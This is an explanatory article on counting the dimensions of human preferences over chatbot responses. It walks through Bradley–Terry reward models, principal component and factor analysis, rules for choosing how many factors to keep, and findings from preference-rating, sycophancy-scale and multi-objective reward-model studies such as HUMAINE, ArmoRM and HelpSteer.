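# How many dimensions human preferences over AI responses have

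## What does it mean to count the dimensions of a preference?

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI responses a person chose, or how they scored them. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these records to train a reward model, which scores responses to predict which ones people would choose. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators also use preference data to rank chatbots.

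People like responses for many reasons, such as being correct, short or kindly worded, and two people may want opposite things from the same response. Researchers have tried to count the dimensions of these preferences, meaning the axes along which responses, judgements or people vary. Their counts run from a handful to several thousand, in large part because they counted different things and used different rules for when to stop.

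### From a choice to a score

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare two anonymous chatbots side by side. Participants picked their own topic, and every message they typed went to both chatbots. After at least three turns, they marked one chatbot as better, or declared a tie, on four named qualities and then overall. Most large preference datasets record only which of two responses won.

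The usual way to turn such records into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this rule. Only differences between scores matter, and cycles are impossible: if A beats B more often than not and B beats C, then A has to beat C as well.

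Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that a typical reward model first uses a language model to convert the prompt and response into an embedding, φ. This is a list of 2,048 numbers for Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is w·φ, where w is the list of weights. The choice between responses A and B therefore depends on w·(φ(A) − φ(B)).

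The reward model scores responses along a single direction, w, in a space with thousands of coordinates. The model's design guarantees that there is only one direction, whatever people prefer. The score can depend on every coordinate, so its fairly accurate predictions of people's choices are not evidence that their preferences are one-dimensional.

### Four things to count

A count of dimensions usually starts from a table of numbers, and its meaning depends on what the rows and columns are.

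Suppose a table of ratings has a row for each response and a column for each scale, such as helpfulness or clarity. Counting the dimensions means counting the distinct judgements behind the scales. People who fill in 30 scales may be making fewer than 30 distinct judgements. In a pilot study, Petrova and colleagues reduced 30 scales to four.

If each row is a pair of responses and the columns are the features on which they differ, the analyst is counting the response features that predict choices. The features may have names (length, formatting, tone) or may be the coordinates of an embedding. The count will miss any feature on which paired responses never differ, however much people care about it.

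Preferences can be put in a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature, recording how strongly that person wants it. Counting dimensions then means counting the axes along which people differ. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, used the language model GPT-5.4 to extract axes with two opposite ends from short texts in which participants described the AI they wanted. It then sorted these axes into six groups. One group runs from warm and human-like to distant and machine-like, and there were users at both ends. The grouping algorithm takes the number of groups as an input, so six is at least as much a setting as a finding.

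Value surveys also have a row for each person, but the columns hold answers about life in general, such as how much someone cares about good grades or about deciding for themselves how to spend their free time. The analyst is counting the values people report. The table contains no AI responses, so separate evidence is needed to show that a reported value affects anyone's choice between two responses.

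These counts can differ widely for the same set of ratings. If all raters cared only about accuracy and marked wrong answers down on all thirty scales, their ratings would contain one judgement. A model that predicts their choices might still need hundreds of features, because answers can be wrong in many ways. The number of axes along which the raters differ from one another would be zero.

### Principal components and factors

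Researchers mostly count dimensions with two statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated axes in data and ranks them by how much variance each explains. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measured scales with a few unobserved factors.

Take three scales, helpfulness, clarity and correctness, and suppose that each pair correlates at 0.8 across a large set of ratings. The analyst rescales each to a variance of 1 and writes down the correlation matrix:

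$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

PCA first finds the weighted sum of the scales that has the largest variance, where the squared weights must add up to 1. Here the three weights are equal, and the variance of the sum is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. PCA then finds the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many of these sums, called components, as scales. The other two eigenvalues are both 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of scales, so the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. A scale's loading is its correlation with a component, and here all three scales have a loading of 0.93 on the first component.

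Factor analysis starts from the same matrix with a different model of where it came from. In the notation of Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, the ratings x are

$$x = \Lambda \xi + \delta,$$

where ξ holds the unobserved factors, Λ the loadings, and δ whatever is peculiar to each scale, including noise. One factor with loadings of 0.89 reproduces every correlation in the example, since 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8, and leaves each scale with a variance of 0.2 of its own. So one factor accounts for everything the scales share. PCA needs all three components to account for everything in the table, because it has no separate place to put the noise.

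When there is more than one factor, the axes can be rotated without changing how well they fit the data. For example, we could add three scales, for warmth, politeness and humour, that correlate at 0.8 with each other and at only 0.3 with the original three. The eigenvalues of the six-scale matrix are then 3.5, 1.7 and four of 0.2. Every scale loads at 0.76 on the first component, which looks like general approval. On the second, the original three load at +0.53 and the new ones at −0.53, which looks like "substance rather than charm". If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, each scale loads at 0.92 on one axis and 0.16 on the other, and the axes look like substance and charm. The analyst chooses between such descriptions, usually for ease of interpretation, because the data determine only the plane in which the axes lie. The names that researchers give to dimensions are therefore less certain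 than the number of dimensions.

The number is not very secure either. One way to avoid a cut-off altogether is the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli (2007) define in *The Effective Rank*. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Their definition uses singular values, which for a correlation matrix are the same as the eigenvalues. The effective rank is 1 if one axis accounts for all the variance, and k if the variance is spread evenly over k axes. For the three scales, the variance shares are 0.867, 0.067 and 0.067, which give an entropy of 0.485 and an effective rank of about 1.6.

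The scales in the example share only one judgement, so the figure of 1.6 does not mean that they share part of a second. The extra 0.6 comes from what is unique to each scale, and it grows as scales are added. The table gives the counts for three scales and for thirty, with every pair correlating at 0.8 in both cases.

| Way of counting | 3 scales | 30 scales |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above 0 | 3 | 30 |
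| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 2 | 15 |
| Effective rank | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Eigenvalues above 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common factors | 1 | 1 |

### Rules for stopping

In real data the eigenvalues decline gradually, so the analyst has to decide how many components to keep. The most popular rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) gives the rationale that a component should explain at least as much variance as one of the original variables. But chance correlations in a finite sample push some eigenvalues above 1 even when there is no underlying factor.

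The scree test uses a plot instead of a fixed threshold. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps those before the bend, which takes some judgement when there are two bends or none.

Parallel analysis compares the real eigenvalues with those that arise by chance. As *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes it, the method generates a hundred or so tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and computes their eigenvalues. It keeps a real component only while its eigenvalue exceeds the average (or the 95th percentile) of the corresponding random eigenvalues.

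In held-out prediction, the analyst fits models with one factor, two factors and so on to part of the data, then keeps the one that, without refitting, best predicts the rest. In the simulations of *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024), a method of this kind slightly outperformed parallel analysis and the other established rules.

*Risky Business* (van der Eijk and Rose, 2015) tested rules for counting dimensions on 2,400 simulated surveys in which the answers reflected exactly one dimension plus random error. Each survey had 2,000 respondents and between five and ten questions with five ordered answers, much like the scales on which people rate chatbots. With ten questions and a normally distributed population, the eigenvalue rule found too many dimensions in 55% of the surveys and parallel analysis in 36%. Using correlations designed for ordered answers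 cut those figures to 6% and 5%. An automated scree test never overcounted, although other researchers have reported that it undercounts. The standard significance test of one factor against two performed worst, rejecting the correct answer almost every time. A small second or third factor in a set of ratings may therefore be an artifact of the method used to count factors.

Methods for counting factors can also disagree widely when a sample is very large. In *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), which uses measurements of computer programs, parallel analysis kept 21 factors, the eigenvalue rule kept 5, and the scree plot suggested anything from 2 to 7. The paper attributes the disagreement to parallel analysis overcounting when a dataset is very large. Preference datasets are often very large, and the one Luo and colleagues analysed has 550,000 pairs.

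Preacher and colleagues think researchers should ask how many factors are best for a stated purpose, not how many there truly are, because any real process that generates answers is more complicated than a factor model. They analysed the answers that 212 Colorado high-school students gave in 1969 to a 30-item questionnaire designed to measure three values (academic achievement, social love and independence). They selected three factors using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily, and five using a measure of misfit per degree of freedom. Using Akaike's information criterion, which has a lighter penalty and is meant for predicting new data, they selected eight. When they tested the models on another 213 students, the seven-factor model predicted best.

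So the same answers to thirty questions supported three, five, seven or eight values. In their simulations, held-out prediction favoured more factors as samples grew, because with more data even a weak factor can be estimated well enough to improve prediction. A count based on held-out prediction therefore depends partly on how much data the researchers had.

### Shared taste and disagreement

None of these rules helps if the analyst has already averaged across raters and erased the dimension to be counted. Suppose half the raters want bullet points and half want prose, equally strongly. A bulleted response scores +1 and the same content in prose scores −1 for the first group, and the scores are reversed for the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this two-point difference means that raters in the first group pick the bulleted version 88% of the time and raters in the second pick it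 12% of the time. When everyone's choices are pooled, the bulleted version wins exactly half the time.

A reward model trained on the pooled data has to give the two versions equal scores, so it can be right on only 50% of these pairs. A model that was given each rater's group would be right on 88%. The average preference for bullet points is zero, but a table with a row for each person contains a full dimension of disagreement, which PCA would find immediately.

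A population that did not care about formatting would produce the same even split in the pooled judgements. If each anonymous rater judges only one pair, no analysis can tell the two populations apart, so the same people need to judge more than one. Indifferent raters who see two such pairs make the same choice both times in 50% of cases, while raters from the divided population do so in 79%.

Accuracy is probably closer to the reverse case. If everyone wants it equally strongly, the average preference is strong and the variance between people is zero, so a count of the dimensions on which people disagree leaves out what may be the most important quality.

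Both cases fit into one expression. Write the weights of person u as

$$w_u = \bar{w} + v_u,$$

where w̄ is the shared direction, the same for everybody, and v_u is the per-user term, the way in which that person departs from it. Shared taste is a single direction however many features it draws on. Disagreement has as many dimensions as the per-user terms span, and a low-rank reward model, which writes each person's scores as a weighted mix of a few basis reward functions, is a bet that this number is small.

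Petrova and colleagues similarly split their data by group. They give each chatbot an overall skill score, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall among 28 models, so raters shared much of their taste. But a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because people who prefer bullet points and people who prefer prose could be equally common in every age group, and their preferences would then cancel out within each group.

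### A few axes, or too many to reduce

Some researchers hold that a few axes are enough because a person's preferences are related. Someone who dislikes long answers probably dislikes long introductions too, so a few underlying tendencies can summarize many specific preferences. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) explicitly assumes that each user's preferences lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of everything a user might want. There is also a practical argument for using few axes, even if preferences really vary along hundreds. A chatbot may have data on only a few dozen of a user's choices. With so little data, a model with a few well-estimated axes will often predict the user's next choice better than a model with hundreds of badly estimated ones.

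The opposing view is that preferences cannot be compressed without losing what matters. *From Weights to Words* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. It tested how much of the variation between AI responses named qualities can capture. Fifteen qualities, including conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance, captured about 6% of the variance in the differences between responses, roughly 14% of what the best fifteen unnamed axes could capture.

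This is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation measures how responses differ without using people's choices. The missing 94% may include many differences in wording that nobody cares about. Distance between embeddings is also a loose guide to how people react. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) compared the embeddings of 50 personality statements with the answers of 874,434 people. Oppositely worded statements about the same trait, which people answer in opposite ways, were about as close together in the embeddings as statements about different traits.

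A better argument for the same view is that an axis can be important even if it explains little variance. In Petrova and colleagues' data, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% of overall verdicts. Ordinary conversations seldom test safety. A method that ranks axes by variance would discard this one early, although a user who received dangerous advice would rank it first. Ranking by variance also undervalues rare needs. Suppose one user in fifty relies on a screen reader and cannot use answers laid out as tables. That split contributes about a thirteenth as much variance as an even split of the same strength would, and most stopping rules would treat it as noise.

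Someone who favours a few axes can accept the example and reply that such a user should tell the chatbot what they need. That works for needs people can name. For other needs, discarding the remaining axes is harmless if they contain only noise. But if those axes capture real but uncommon preferences, a model steered along only a few axes will suit most people and keep failing the same minority.

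## When people rate a response on many scales, how many separate judgements do they make?

Before their main study, Petrova and colleagues ran a pilot to find out which qualities to ask about. They recruited 514 people representative of the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, choosing a product to buy and learning about day trading, using a different chatbot for each. They rated their experience on 30 scales. Seven covered broad categories such as helpfulness and trustworthiness, 21 covered narrower qualities within those categories, such as accuracy and transparency, and the other two covered speed and whether the person would use the chatbot again.

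### From 30 scales to four

The researchers first checked that the ratings were suitable for factor analysis, using the Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure, which runs from 0 to 1. The value was 0.931. The measure compares the correlation between each pair of scales with the correlation that remains when all the other scales are held constant. A high value means that many scales share the same variation, but it is not evidence for any particular number of factors. Thirty scales that all reflected a single judgement and correlated at 0.8 would give a value of 0.998.

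Four eigenvalues were above 1, so the eigenvalue rule gives four factors. The rule often overcounts, but chance probably doesn't explain the smaller factors here. If all 30 scales reflected one judgement and correlated at 0.6, the second-largest eigenvalue in a sample of 514 would be only about 0.6. The smaller factors could still come from the questionnaire, since people may answer questions in the same category similarly.

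Petrova and colleagues then fitted models with three, four and five factors. In the three-factor and five-factor models, some scales had a communality above 1, a problem known as a Heywood case. Communality is the share of a scale's variance that the common factors explain, so it can't exceed 1. Petrova and colleagues attribute the problem to too many factors or to problematic scales. Too many factors could explain why the five-factor model failed, but if three were too many, four would be too, and the four-factor model was more stable. Scales that nearly duplicated each other could have caused both failures.

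The researchers also tried confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides in advance which scales belong to which factor and checks how well the data fit. They expected five factors: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. But some estimated correlations between factors were above 1, including one of 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, but these estimates correct for noise in the ratings, and the correction can overshoot. For example, if two sets of ratings correlate at 0.96 and each has a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.96/0.95, or 1.01. So the participants may have had separate ideas of effectiveness and good reasoning, but their ratings contained no detectable difference between the two.

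Petrova and colleagues settled on four scales as a balance between what the data supported and what seemed conceptually useful. They reported Cronbach's alpha for each, which measures how consistently a group of ratings goes together. For k ratings with an average correlation of r, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to work back from alpha to the average correlation.

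| Final scale | Ratings combined | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 | 0.80 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 | 0.80 |
| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 | 0.58 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 | 0.61 |

High alphas are evidence that the ratings within each scale belong together, but not that the four scales differ. If all 30 ratings correlated at 0.6, any eight of them would have an alpha of 0.92, about the same as the trust scale. The paper concludes that task effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness blended into one construct, and that trust was somewhat more distinct. Yet the final list puts adaptiveness and task performance on separate scales. The statistical evidence for four separate judgements is therefore weaker than the evidence for far fewer than 30.

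Two features of the pilot may also have made the ratings more alike than the judgements behind them. Some people give high marks to everything, which makes all the scales correlate even if those people judge each quality separately. The researchers also used a regression model to adjust the ratings to the national population. They do not say whether the factor analysis used the adjusted ratings, but if it did, the adjustment would have reduced noise and raised the correlations.

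### What 65% of the variance means

Generosity matters much less in the main study, because participants compared two chatbots and a generous rater cannot call both better. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by Prolific, which runs the project, covers data collected up to June 2026, including 50,769 votes with a clear winner. It reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variance across the five ratings (the four qualities and the overall verdict). Prolific concludes that people mostly record one general preference between the chatbots.

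The report does not say which kind of factor analysis produced the 65%, and this affects how closely related the ratings must be. Suppose all five correlate equally, at r. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 4r, so if 65% is the first principal component's share of the variance,

$$\frac{1 + 4r}{5} = 0.65, \qquad r \approx 0.56.$$

If 65% is instead the share of variance explained by a common factor, each squared loading is 0.65, and so is r, the correlation between ratings. For the same correlations, the first principal component explains a larger share than the common factor because it also includes some noise. It would explain 20% even if the five ratings were unrelated.

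The same gap appears in real data. For *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 people in the UK to rate the chatbot they used most on eight principles, including accuracy, fairness and data security. In the half of the sample used for exploration, the first principal component accounted for 64.3% of the variance, and a single common factor explained, on average, 59% of the variance in a rating. Parallel analysis supported one factor, so in this case people who trusted a chatbot to be accurate generally trusted it to protect their data too.

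Prolific's figure is harder to interpret because one of the five ratings is the overall verdict. Even if people judged the four named qualities independently and added up the results to reach a verdict, the verdict would correlate at 0.5 with each quality, and the first component would account for 40% of the variance. If people did reach their verdicts by adding up the four ratings, a share of 65% would require an average correlation of only 0.42 among the qualities. A fairer test would analyse only the other four ratings.

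Five ratings are also too few to reveal more than two common factors, because a three-factor model would have 12 free loadings to estimate from only 10 correlations. The pilot had six or eight questions for each of its four scales, whereas the main study had one. The main study's single factor is therefore not evidence that the pilot's four factors were wrong.

Prolific also reports that the loadings vary by less than 0.04 between demographic groups, including people in the US and the UK, different ethnic groups, and people aged 18 to 34 and over 55. This suggests that the five ratings correlate in much the same way in each group, though the groups may still prefer different chatbots. If younger people preferred one chatbot on all five ratings and older people preferred the other on all five, the loadings in the two groups would be identical.

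### A halo, or a better chatbot?

Prolific attributes the single factor to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgements of specific qualities. Someone who enjoys a conversation might rate the chatbot as more trustworthy without considering whether it was. Psychologists have documented halo effects in ratings since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had language models score one criterion at a time to avoid the same problem.

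*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) compared an individual rater's scores for second-language learners' writing with reference scores for three aspects of that writing. The rater's overall score correlated at 0.76 with the reference score for logicality, while the rater's own logicality score correlated at only 0.72. The results for the other two aspects were similar. This may be a halo effect, in which raters rely on an overall impression when they score each aspect, but an overall score may also just be less noisy.

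But ratings can correlate without any halo. If one chatbot in a comparison was much more capable, a fair rater would prefer it on several scales. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes the same point about essays, where strong writers tend to do well on every trait. Trained human raters' trait scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. The study estimated the halo by removing the part of these correlations that came from the essays' quality. For one set of essays, the estimates for human raters were between 0 and 0.07 in one analysis, but 0.36 and 0.47 in another that calibrated the scores differently. Prolific reports no such correction, so its 65% combines any halo with real differences between chatbots.

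The tie rates are evidence against a complete halo. Since 65% of the trust ratings were ties but only 10% of the overall verdicts were, people chose an overall winner but called trust a tie in at least 55% of comparisons. With a complete halo, they would have rated the winner higher on trust too. Ties were also common for task performance, at 32% among people aged 18 to 34 and 39% among those 55 and over. They were less common for communication style, at between 17% and 20% in every age group.

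The ties limit how strongly the ratings can correlate. Suppose each rating counts as +1 for one chatbot, −1 for the other and 0 for a tie, and the two chatbots win equally often. Given these tie rates, the correlation between trust and the overall verdict could not exceed 0.62, even if the trust rating never contradicted the verdict. A low correlation for trust might therefore mean only that ordinary conversations gave people little to judge or, as Petrova and colleagues also suggest, that the chatbots had become similarly safe.

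Some people did contradict their overall verdicts. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes by whether the winning chatbot also won on each of the four qualities. In about 42% of votes, it won on all of them, with at most one tie. In another 41%, it won on fewer qualities and tied on the rest. In the remaining 17%, the losing chatbot won on at least one quality. Careless clicking could produce some of these contradictions, but contradictions on trust were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. Individuals also tended to repeat the same pattern of judgement.

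The chatbots' rankings also suggest that people make some separate judgements. If every rating were a general impression plus random error, the errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so the chatbots would finish in the same order on every scale. But Petrova and colleagues found that Grok 3 ranked second of 28 on task performance and eighth on communication style, while Magistral Medium ranked second on fluidity and twelfth on trust. Many models were too close together for small differences in rank to mean much, but these differences are fairly large. The best reading of the HUMAINE data is that a general preference dominates the ratings, and that people also make weaker judgements about particular qualities.

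### A single quality that split into three

A scale for measuring sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, gave a very different result. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, wrote 30 statements about sycophancy. In three studies, a total of 877 people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated how well the statements described the chatbot. In the first study, a scree plot and parallel analysis supported three factors within this seemingly single quality, which together explained 38.3% of the variance.

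The researchers kept eight statements in three groups. Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's views without questioning them, obsequiousness covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please, and excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation. In the third study, with 295 new participants, a three-factor model fitted significantly better than a one-factor model.

The low figure of 38.3% means that the individual statements contained a lot of noise, or meaning that the other statements didn't share. It doesn't show that sycophancy is more multidimensional than the HUMAINE ratings, where one factor explained 65%. The share rose considerably after the researchers removed the weaker statements. Squaring the loadings from the third study gives an average of 60% for the three factors together.

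The best evidence for separate judgements is that the groups of statements related differently to trust. In the second study, people trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious (a correlation of −0.26) and more if they found it excited (+0.24), while uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust (−0.01). The third study produced nearly the same pattern. A single judgement could not easily produce correlations in opposite directions. These differences are hidden in the total sycophancy score, which had a correlation with trust of only −0.08 in the second study.

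The three judgements still overlapped, with correlations between the factors ranging from 0.27 to 0.62 in the second study and from 0.44 to 0.58 in the third. Rehani and colleagues estimate that a general sycophancy factor accounts for 70% of the variance in the total score in the second study and 61% in the third. Some of this overlap comes from the experiment's design. The researchers instructed some chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and others to challenge the user, so agreement and flattery rose and fell together.

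### Why some questionnaires divide and others do not

One reason is that HUMAINE's four qualities are all merits, while many of the sycophancy statements describe behaviour that some people like and others dislike. A person who likes a chatbot has a reason to rate it highly on every merit. But someone can say that a chatbot questioned the user's assumptions without saying whether that was good. People who all like a chatbot can therefore still give different answers about what it did.

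The factors a study can find also depend on how many questions it asks about each quality. Yankouskaya and colleagues asked one question for each of their eight principles. If people had a separate opinion about data security, it would have affected only one rating, and the analysis would have counted it as unique variance, along with noise. Finding a security factor would have required several questions about security. Rehani and colleagues had two or three statements for each factor. In their first study, they kept only statements that loaded above 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.30 on any other. This rule removes statements on the border between two factors, so the eight remaining statements look more neatly divided than the original 30 would.

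Wording can create a factor by itself. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) began with 49 statements about emotional attachment to AI, some worded so that agreeing meant less attachment. These reversed statements formed a separate factor regardless of their content, so the researchers removed them all. Two of Rehani and colleagues' three statements about uncritical agreement are also reversed, and the ratings of those two had more in common than the factor could explain. But the third statement, that the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, is worded positively and loaded strongly on the same factor, so wording probably doesn't fully explain it.

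Wording is harder to separate from meaning in a questionnaire about health advice. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, gave 385 people in the UK a medical scenario and an AI's advice on whether to seek care. The participants' answers to ten statements fitted a model with two factors, trust and distrust, very well. The trust statements were about expecting the advice to help, and the distrust statements were about expecting it to do harm. People may hold both attitudes at once, or they may respond differently to positively and negatively worded statements.

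The same questionnaire can produce different counts. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a short questionnaire with two dimensions, emotional closeness to language models and willingness to rely on them. *Talk2AI* (2026) gave an Italian version to 336 people, and the eigenvalues again suggested a second factor. But the scree plot did not support it, and in a forced two-factor solution some statements loaded on both factors. The study dropped one statement and kept a single factor. The population, the language and the rule for choosing the number of factors differed or may have differed, so it is not clear which changed the count.

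A quality can also fail to form a separate factor because the responses hardly vary on it. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of AI-written feedback for students, clarity barely correlated with the total score (0.10). Nearly all the feedback was fluent, so raters had few unclear examples to mark down. Clarity might well have formed a strong factor if some of the feedback had been badly written.

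The count also depends on whether the rater is a person or a language model. In *Dean of LLM Tutors*, several qualities were positively correlated when humans rated 200 pieces of feedback, but most pairs were almost uncorrelated when language models rated 2,000. By contrast, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found high correlations when they asked four language models to compare chatbot responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most of the correlations between criteria were above 0.93, so the five scores gave little more information than one score would. Scoring each criterion separately changed the scores but not the ranking of the chatbots. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that the high correlations do not come from scoring all the criteria at once.

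In Rehani and colleagues' data, people distinguished uncritical agreement from excitement more clearly than language models did. When a chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic, human raters in the second study saw much more uncritical agreement (a difference of 2.17 standard deviations) but only slightly more excitement (0.46). GPT-4's ratings of the full set of conversations from which the human studies drew showed differences of 4.27 and 3.72. Ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also showed large differences on both.

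## Do reward models with many named objectives really measure that many things?

A multi-objective reward model predicts a score for each of several named attributes of a response, such as correctness or verbosity, and then adds the scores up with weights. Developers can see which attributes contributed most to a response's total and adjust the weights if they disagree, for example by giving verbosity less weight if it accounts for most of the total. But this works only if the scores measure different things. People's ratings of different attributes are strongly correlated, and a reward model trained on those ratings will reproduce the correlations.

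### How ArmoRM combines 19 objectives

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained it on ratings because choices between responses discard information. For example, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3 both become "the second is better". They rescaled ratings from eight datasets to between 0 and 1, and fitted a linear regression for each of the 19 objectives using embeddings from an existing Llama-3 8B reward model. Each response had ratings for only some of the objectives, so each regression used only the responses rated on its objective.

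Most of the predicted scores correlated strongly with predicted verbosity, so a weighted sum of them would have favoured long responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple that made the correlation with verbosity zero in a reference dataset. If a score has the same standard deviation as verbosity and a Pearson correlation with it of 0.6, subtracting 0.6 times the verbosity score removes the correlation and leaves 80% of the standard deviation. This corrects only the average relationship, so longer responses could still score higher for essays and lower for factual questions.

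The last step sets the weights. A small neural network reads the prompt, but not the response, and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained this network on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry model and left everything else unchanged. The final score for response y to prompt x is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big],$$

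where rᵢ is the predicted score on objective i, λᵢ the size of the verbosity correction, and gᵢ(x) the weight for that prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The single-score model that supplied its embeddings scored 83.6. But ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, and Wang and colleagues did not test a version with fewer objectives, so the gain is not evidence that all 19 objectives matter.

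The 19 objectives appear, from their names, to measure fewer than 19 qualities. Helpfulness, complexity and instruction following each appear twice, from different datasets, and one dataset's correctness is close to another's truthfulness. Four more objectives are general scores, not tied to a particular quality. Merging the objectives that match, and combining the four general scores into one, leaves about 12. Wang and colleagues noticed the similarities but kept the objectives separate because different judges had followed different rules. For example, 200 people in the US rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated another. Some of the objectives therefore differ more in who did the rating than in the quality being rated.

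This matters to researchers who use ArmoRM's 19 outputs as distinct objectives. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained language models on mixtures of these objectives and tested them on five, three of which were new to the models. Success on a new objective is weak evidence of generalisation if that objective nearly duplicates one used in training.

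### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves

Suppose two attributes each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at ρ. The best linear prediction of the second is ρ times the first, and the standard deviation of what remains is

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{so for } \rho = 0.9: \ \sqrt{1-0.81} \approx 0.44.$$

Correctness would then still vary among equally helpful responses, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That is enough to matter when a developer can choose among many responses. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the most correct of 100 equally helpful responses would be about 1.1 standard deviations above their average. The more helpful response would also be the less correct one in 14% of random pairs.

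In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), people first scored two responses separately for helpfulness, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Yet when the two scores were equal, people still consistently preferred one of the responses in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences could also be about helpfulness, since a five-point scale cannot record small differences.

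### Which attributes are nearly the same

The responses in that study came from HelpSteer, a series of datasets from the chip company Nvidia. People scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first dataset, which has 37,000 samples. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) added a second, with 21,362 responses and at least three raters for each rather than one. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. The last two columns show the results of the calculations above for HelpSteer2.

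| Attribute | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 | Free movement (standard deviations) | Pairs ranked in the opposite order to helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 33% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 44% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 48% |

Correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same, while complexity and verbosity are distinct from both. Coherence is in between, but it had little chance to affect helpfulness in HelpSteer2 because the average response scored 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. The published figures do not include correlations between the other attributes, so complexity and verbosity could be almost identical to each other. The five attributes therefore amount to about three or four distinct things.

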